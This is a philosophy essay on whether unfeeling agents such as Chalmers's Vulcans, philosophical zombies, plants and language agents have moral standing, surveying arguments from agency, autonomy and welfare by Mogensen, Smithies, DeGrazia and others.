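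In *Animals and the Agency Account of Moral Status*, Wilcox (2020) describes an agent as able to act on a motivating reason, which combines a desire with a belief about how to satisfy it. The agent need not think about its reasons. A woman who drives to the beach with her mind elsewhere still stops at red lights because she wants to get there safely. If spasms moved her hands and feet in the same way, she would not be acting for a reason. An agent also need not be able to put its beliefs into words. Rats and fish use mental maps, and Wilcox thinks that such a map can combine with a desire for food to give the animal a reason to turn left. A lily that grows towards the light has no such reasons.

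On this account, preventing an agent from getting something it wants as an end in itself harms the agent. Killing an agent usually prevents it from doing things it wanted to do. Making decisions for an agent overrides its choices, which is sometimes wrong even when the agent would benefit.

Wilcox does not accept the third premise, however, because he thinks every agent can feel. He argues that an agent must want something for its own sake, or it would have no reason to do anything else, and that satisfying such a desire produces pleasure. He takes the second point from theories on which, for example, the taste of a cherry is pleasant because the eater wants that taste for its own sake. Those theories explain what makes an experience pleasant, but they don't imply that a being with no experiences would start to have them if it got what it wanted. Someone could therefore accept his account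 of agency and harm and still think that some agents feel nothing.

### Vulcans and zombies

In *Reality+* (2022), Chalmers discusses a being much like Phenumb, which he calls a "Vulcan" after the species in *Star Trek*. Unlike Mr Spock, who has some feelings, Chalmers's Vulcans never find anything pleasant or unpleasant. They still see colours, think consciously and may want to advance science or raise a family. Chalmers thinks it would be monstrous to kill a Vulcan to save an hour on the way to work.

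A philosophical zombie functions just like a human but has no experiences of any kind. Suppose a runaway trolley will kill one conscious human unless you steer it towards five zombies. Chalmers would steer it towards the zombies. He is even tempted to sacrifice a whole planet of zombies to save one conscious chicken, though he wavers about this.

Even if he is right about Vulcans, that doesn't settle what to think about zombies. A Vulcan has both consciousness and goals, and it might matter because of either one or the combination. To separate these possibilities, we also need a being that is conscious but has no goals. In *Hedonic Consciousness and Moral Status*, Declan Smithies describes such a being, the Blob, which drifts along the sea bed. It sees red things and thinks "that is red", but it cannot move itself and is indifferent to everything, including whether it goes on existing.

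The table shows which of these beings would have moral standing on four different criteria.

| Being | Consciousness | Capacity for pleasure or pain | Goals | Consciousness together with goals |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary human | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Vulcan | yes | no | yes | yes |
| Blob | yes | no | no | no |
| Zombie | no | no | yes | no |

Many people will find the last column the most natural. It includes Vulcans and excludes both zombies and the Blob. But then we have to explain why goals matter only in a conscious being.

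### Why exclude zombies?

Smithies thinks that nobody can explain this without excluding Vulcans too. He first questions whether our reactions to the trolley cases are good evidence. It would also be monstrous to destroy a rainforest to shorten a journey to work, but a rainforest has no welfare. It matters because of what it does for other beings, and Vulcans might matter in the same way. Mogensen (2025), in *Once More, Without Feeling*, replies that we can imagine a world where nobody with feelings cares about Vulcans. Killing them there to provide treats for hamsters would still seem wrong. This reply defends the intuition convincingly but doesn't explain it.

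The main argument against Vulcans is roughly as follows:

1. Nothing can be good or bad for a being unless it has desires, or similar attitudes, that give it reasons to act.
2. A mere tendency to bring something about does not give a being a reason to do it.
3. What turns such a tendency into a reason is a disposition to feel pleased at the thought of the outcome.
4. Neither Vulcans nor zombies can feel pleased about anything.
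5. So nothing is good or bad for either of them, and neither has moral standing.

The first premise develops the philosopher Peter Railton's idea that what is good for a person must be able to engage her in some way. It explains why we cannot benefit the Blob by putting red things near it.

To support the second premise, Smithies uses Warren Quinn's example of a man in an odd state that makes him turn on any radio he finds switched off. The man does not want to hear music or news, takes no pleasure in turning radios on, and does not think any good will come of it. His state explains why he presses the button but does not make pressing it sensible, and success does not seem to do him any good.

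Someone could reject the second premise and say that the radio man has a desire simply because he is disposed to act in this way. Vulcans would then have desires, but so would zombies, since they are disposed to act in the same ways. Someone who wants to include Vulcans and exclude zombies would have to find something else that consciousness contributes.

Chalmers holds that consciousness is the source of all value. Smithies objects that something can be valuable without being good for anyone. In an example he takes from Andrew Lee, the only creature in the universe has nothing but a painful experience. It may be wonderful that consciousness exists there at all, but the creature would be better off without it. Smithies adds that if he faced a permanent coma, he would not care whether he spent it unconscious or with a monotonous tune in his head. These examples are good evidence that bare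 consciousness does not benefit a being that is indifferent to it.

The argument is a bigger problem for Chalmers than for Kagan or Delon, because Chalmers wants to deny zombies moral standing. Kagan can agree that either Vulcans and zombies both have moral standing or both lack it, and conclude that both have it. But he cannot accept the third premise, that a reason to act depends on the capacity to feel pleased.

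That premise faces a good objection. Quinn himself thought that the radio man lacked a belief that turning on radios was worth doing. A Vulcan doctor who believes that her patient's pain is bad seems to have an excellent reason to give him morphine, even if the thought of his recovery gives her no pleasure. Smithies replies that a belief only passes on whatever justification it has, so it cannot be the source of the reason. But as Mogensen points out, the doctor's belief could get its justification from perception, intuition or what other people have told her, and nothing shows that the justification must come from a feeling.

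Judgements that something is good need not be feelings, even if they are not beliefs about the world. Some philosophers would say that an unfeeling being cannot really make such judgements, on the grounds that they are not beliefs. In Allan Gibbard's theory, however, judging that an action makes sense means accepting a rule that permits it. This involves a tendency to follow the rule and to defend it in discussion, and a Vulcan could do both.

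### Two senses of "desire"

The Vulcan doctor has a reason to help her patient, but that does not imply that helping him is good for her. A serious objection to the original argument rests on this point. Mogensen distinguishes two senses of "desire". In one, a person desires whatever she intentionally acts to bring about. In the other, she desires something only if it attracts her, meaning she would have some positive feeling about it in the right conditions.

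Suppose a man spends his Saturday helping a colleague move house, only because he promised to. He dreads it beforehand and dislikes it throughout. He wanted to keep his promise in the first sense, and he did, but it would be strange to say that his Saturday went well for him. Chris Heathwood uses cases like this to argue that only desires in the second sense affect our welfare.

If he is right, the argument from thwarted aims depends on an ambiguity. The second premise, that success is good for a being, is plausible for desires that involve attraction, while the third, that unfeeling beings can have aims, is plausible for desires that involve only action. Using one sense of "desire" throughout removes the ambiguity but makes one of the premises doubtful.

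A being could also have desires that it feels but has no tendency to act on. Galen Strawson imagined "Weather Watchers", who have strong feelings about the weather but no disposition to do anything about it. They would show no goal-directed behaviour, but a week of rain could make them miserable. So even if pursuing goals is enough for moral standing, a being could have standing without pursuing any.

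Dale Dorsey thinks something can be good for a person because she values it, and that valuing need not involve feeling. His example is Stan, a successful lawyer in a big city who believes he would be better off in a small town near his family. Stan is too exhausted by work to be excited by the idea, but he still seems to value it. Mogensen answers that Stan's exhaustion is probably hiding a real attraction. He asks us to imagine that Stan enjoys his work and the noise of the city, and that whenever he visits the small town he becomes glum and finds it hard to get out of bed. In that case, Stan's belief that he would be better off there looks like a mistake.

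This is persuasive about Stan, because his feelings show that the town doesn't suit him, but a Vulcan has no feelings that could contradict her judgement. Someone might also say that achievement is good for anyone who has it. Mogensen replies that achievement requires effort, which plausibly requires the capacity for unpleasant feelings. But a Vulcan who tries forty ways to prove a theorem before one works has made an effort in an ordinary sense. So the objection does not refute the argument from thwarted aims, but it shows that the argument's defenders need a theory of welfare that many philosophers reject.

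### Whether an unfeeling being can care

DeGrazia (2022), in *Robots with Moral Status?*, presents the sentientist view that a being without pleasant or unpleasant experiences "cannot care what happens to it", so it has no interests and nobody can act for its sake.

DeGrazia considers an objection from Frances Kamm, who imagines beings like angels that have no pleasant or unpleasant experiences but want to follow the moral law. She suggests that stopping them would thwart an interest of theirs. DeGrazia replies that if the angels care whether they succeed, they will tend to feel frustrated when they fail, so they are sentient after all. If they feel nothing, he argues, they are invulnerable, and he thinks that much of the point of moral standing is to protect the vulnerable.

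According to the first half of this reply, caring depends on feeling. The two usually go together in humans, but that does not show that they must. A father who gets up every night for a sick child may be too exhausted to feel anything, and we would not say that he had stopped caring. But he would presumably feel something if he were rested, so the example does not prove that a being with no capacity for feeling could care.

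The second half is weaker. The angels cannot suffer, but others can trap them, deceive them or destroy what they have spent centuries building. They are invulnerable only if nothing but suffering can make a being worse off, which is the point in dispute. DeGrazia holds his view tentatively and allows readers to amend it to say that a conscious being has standing if it is sentient or has values. The amended view would include Vulcans but still exclude zombies, because it requires consciousness.

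### Respect without welfare

Mogensen agrees with sentientists that a being without feelings has no welfare, but he denies that it must therefore lack moral standing. He thinks autonomy can give a being standing even when nothing is good or bad for it, so he replaces the first premise of the argument from thwarted aims.

He describes an agent called Artemis, who might be an alien or a robot. She reflects on what is worth doing and acts on her conclusions. Her judgements are reasonably accurate and consistent, and she understands her situation well enough to choose sensibly. Nobody has implanted her values by bypassing her control over her own mind. These conditions, which do not include feeling, are enough for autonomy.

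We owe other people some things that do not depend on their welfare. If your housemate is a vegan, it would be wrong to slip a little meat into her stew, even if she would never notice and would be healthier for it. Whether she avoids meat for her health or on moral grounds, we have to respect her decision because it is hers. Mogensen argues that if this respect does not depend on whether the decision benefits the person, we could owe the same respect to Artemis.

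The ethics of killing supports the view that goals without feeling can ground moral standing. Most people don't think that murdering a depressed woman of 80 is much less wrong than murdering a cheerful woman of 20, though death usually takes more future happiness from the younger woman. If killing persons is wrong mainly because it violates their authority over their own lives, it is also wrong to kill a Vulcan, who has goals but no feelings. Consciousness alone is a weaker explanation of why such killing is wrong. Mogensen imagines an animal fixed to the sea bed that experiences only one low, muffled tone, and doubts that it matters much more than an unconscious organism.

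A sentientist could reply that we respect other people's choices only because people can be better or worse off. But this would leave it unclear why respect so often requires us to let people make themselves worse off. The argument is therefore a good one for someone who already accepts duties of respect, but not for a utilitarian who thinks that all our duties derive from welfare. Mogensen says that he has set such theories aside.

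Unfeeling beings would also have a different kind of standing from ours. A stranger has a much stronger claim on us when he asks for money to buy medicine than when he asks for money to give to his church, even if the church matters more to him. Artemis's projects would be like the gift to the church. We would have to let her pursue them, but we would not have the same duty to help. On Mogensen's account, we owe Artemis respect for her decisions. This is hard to fit into Oesterheld's formula, which adds up how far each being's goals succeed, because respect is not an amount of success.

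### Could a zombie be autonomous?

The description of Artemis does not include consciousness. A zombie with the same abilities but no consciousness would seem to be autonomous too. Mogensen leaves open whether it would have moral standing, but he considers several ways to exclude such a being.

One option is to say that autonomy matters only in a conscious being, which is the view in the last column of the table. Kagan worries that this resembles prejudice. If overriding a conscious being's decision is wrong, we seem to need a reason to ignore the same treatment of someone who differs only in lacking consciousness. A sentientist can answer that the treatment is not the same, because in a zombie there is nobody to insult. But that answer assumes that only conscious beings can be victims, so it will not persuade Kagan.

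Another possibility is that autonomous agents must be conscious. To govern herself, an agent has to combine information from different parts of her mind and sometimes examine her own desires. According to global workspace and higher-order theories, processes of roughly this kind make us conscious. If one of those theories is true, an autonomous zombie may be as impossible as water without hydrogen. But we can still imagine one, and some philosophers think a moral theory should give the right answer even about impossible cases.

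A third approach, which Mogensen finds more promising, starts from what makes a belief justified. When you see snow in the garden, how the garden looks to you is part of what justifies your belief that it has snowed. People with blindsight say they see nothing in part of their visual field, but can often guess correctly what is there. They don't seem to be justified in believing that an object is there until they learn that their guesses are reliable. A zombie, which has no conscious experience, would be in that position about everything it perceives. If autonomy requires justified beliefs about the world, zombies are not autonomous.

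If this works, it answers Smithies's challenge, because it excludes zombies for a reason that does not apply to Vulcans, who see the snow as we do. But it depends on a disputed theory of knowledge. On a rival theory, a belief is justified if it comes from a reliable process, and a zombie's eyes are as reliable as ours. It would also be odd if a being's justification for believing that it had snowed determined whether we may kill that being.

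### Agency without sentience in nature

Godfrey-Smith thinks that simple agents without feeling are all around us, unlike the Vulcans and zombies that philosophers have imagined. He doubts that a creature could be as complex as a human and behave normally with no pleasant or unpleasant experiences, but he attributes a basic form of agency without sentience to plants and single cells. In a 2019 experiment, for example, researchers played the sound of a flying bee to evening primroses. Within three minutes, the flowers made sweeter nectar, which probably attracts pollinators. The flowers also vibrated in response to the sound, so they may have been acting as ears.

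Godfrey-Smith sees no reason to think that the plant's lack of feeling makes what it seeks a different kind of good. This is a problem for theories that start from agency but protect only sentient beings. In *Justice for Animals* (2023), Martha Nussbaum says that injustice consists in wrongfully thwarting a creature's significant striving. She excludes plants, and contrasts creatures that feel drawn to what is good with those that only move mechanically. The primrose doesn't fit either description well, because it responds flexibly and usefully to its surroundings but, as far as we know, feels nothing.

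He does not conclude that plants have moral standing, because he thinks agency does not matter without sentience. In complex sentient beings, he thinks it matters a great deal, and for more than the feelings it produces. He admits that it is not very systematic to treat agency as important in some beings and irrelevant in others. He can accept this because he thinks we decide where the boundaries of moral concern should be, even though we discover which beings are sentient. No fact makes such a decision correct, though some decisions are more reasonable than others.

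He stops at sentience because, he argues, respect for agency developed among humans as a way of organising life between people who make plans and argue about them. A plant's agency is so different that he sees little reason to extend the same respect to it. This argument is sensible for primroses but works much less well for Kagan's robots, which also make plans and argue about them. To exclude the robots, he would need a reason based on their lack of feeling rather than on how much their agency differs from ours.

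### Unfeeling artificial agents

In *AI Wellbeing* (2025), Simon Goldstein and Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini apply these arguments to AI systems. They argue that leading theories of mind and welfare together imply that some existing systems have welfare, and that a system might have it without being conscious. They focus mainly on language agents, which combine a language model with a written memory and a procedure for making plans.

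Joon Sung Park and colleagues (2023) built a village of 25 such agents. They gave one, Isabella, the intention of holding a Valentine's Day party at her café. She invited other agents, some of them passed the news on, and five turned up. On a theory that defines desires by what they lead a system to do, Isabella wanted the party. If nobody had come, her desire would have been frustrated, and on a simple desire theory of welfare that would have been bad for her.

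The ambiguity of "desire" matters a great deal. The programs steered Isabella towards a party, but nothing in the experiment shows that the party attracted her. It is also unclear whose desire it was, because the same language model that writes Isabella's plans can write the plans of a guest who would rather stay at home. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini claim only that there is a significant probability that some systems have welfare now or soon will.

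Like Mogensen, Howells-Whitaker and Lazar do not base moral standing on welfare. They rely instead on Rawls's two capacities, which they think a system could have without feeling, though engineers would probably have to build them in deliberately. To the objection that only suffering matters, they reply that nobody would describe what we owe other humans as just managing their feelings. An artificial person would have claims, but not necessarily the same ones as a human, since it might be easy to copy and might have different reasons to cooperate.

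Mogensen suggests that early conscious machines might be able to reason and plan without feeling pleasure or pain, because some theories of emotion say that feelings depend on sensing the state of one's own body. On his account, such machines would deserve respect if they were autonomous. His requirement that nobody has implanted an agent's values could be hard for a trained system to meet. But DeGrazia points out that humans also get their first values from genes and upbringing, and that a robot could revise its values as it learned.

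Bradley and Saad (2025), in *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment*, say that a system deserves moral consideration if there is a non-negligible chance that it is a moral patient. By that standard, we would not need to be sure that Kagan is right before taking unfeeling agents into account. But this would be a response to doubt about whether they have standing, and it does not support the idea that they have a small amount of it.

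### From a Vulcan to a thermostat

These philosophers use the word "agency" for very different abilities, and their arguments depend on which they mean.

| Ability | Argument that relies on it | Thermostat | Rat | Vulcan |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reach the same outcome in different conditions | Moral weight rises with goal-directedness | yes | yes | yes |
| Act on something like a desire and a belief | Thwarting a being's desires harms it | no | yes | yes |
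| Judge what is worth doing and act on the judgement | We must respect autonomous choices | no | probably not | yes |
| Have a sense of justice and a conception of the good | Persons are equal members of society | no | no | yes, in principle |

Kagan, Delon and Mogensen treat agency as a way to qualify for moral standing, alongside sentience. Wilcox treats it as the only way, but requires that agents act for reasons. On all these views, a system's goals count only if it has certain abilities, so someone can accept that it is wrong to kill a Vulcan and still give a thermostat no moral weight. Tomasik, by contrast, holds that moral weight rises gradually from thermostats to people and that goal-directed behaviour contributes to it at every level.

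We can test whether the arguments still apply to simpler agents by imagining a Vulcan who loses her abilities one at a time. First she loses the ability to ask whether her aims are worth pursuing. She no longer makes the kind of decisions we must respect in a vegan housemate, so the argument from autonomy stops applying. She can still want to reach the other side of a room and be thwarted by a locked door, so the argument from thwarted desires might still apply. Then she loses her memories, her plans and her picture of the room, until she has only a tendency to switch on any radio that is off.

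At that point she is much like a thermostat. The best reply to the radio man example was that he had no belief that his action was worthwhile. That reply supports moral standing for Vulcans, who can have such beliefs, but not for thermostats, which can't. A weaker definition of "aim" makes it easier to show that unfeeling things have aims, but harder to show that it matters whether they achieve them.

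A defender of graded weight could answer that the Vulcan lost her abilities gradually, so her moral weight should also have fallen gradually and never reached zero. A gradual fall is reasonable, because planning, reflection and responsiveness to reasons all come in degrees, so any threshold based on them will have borderline cases, as the thresholds for life and personhood do. But weight can fall gradually and still reach zero, so the gradual loss does not show that a bare tendency has any moral weight.
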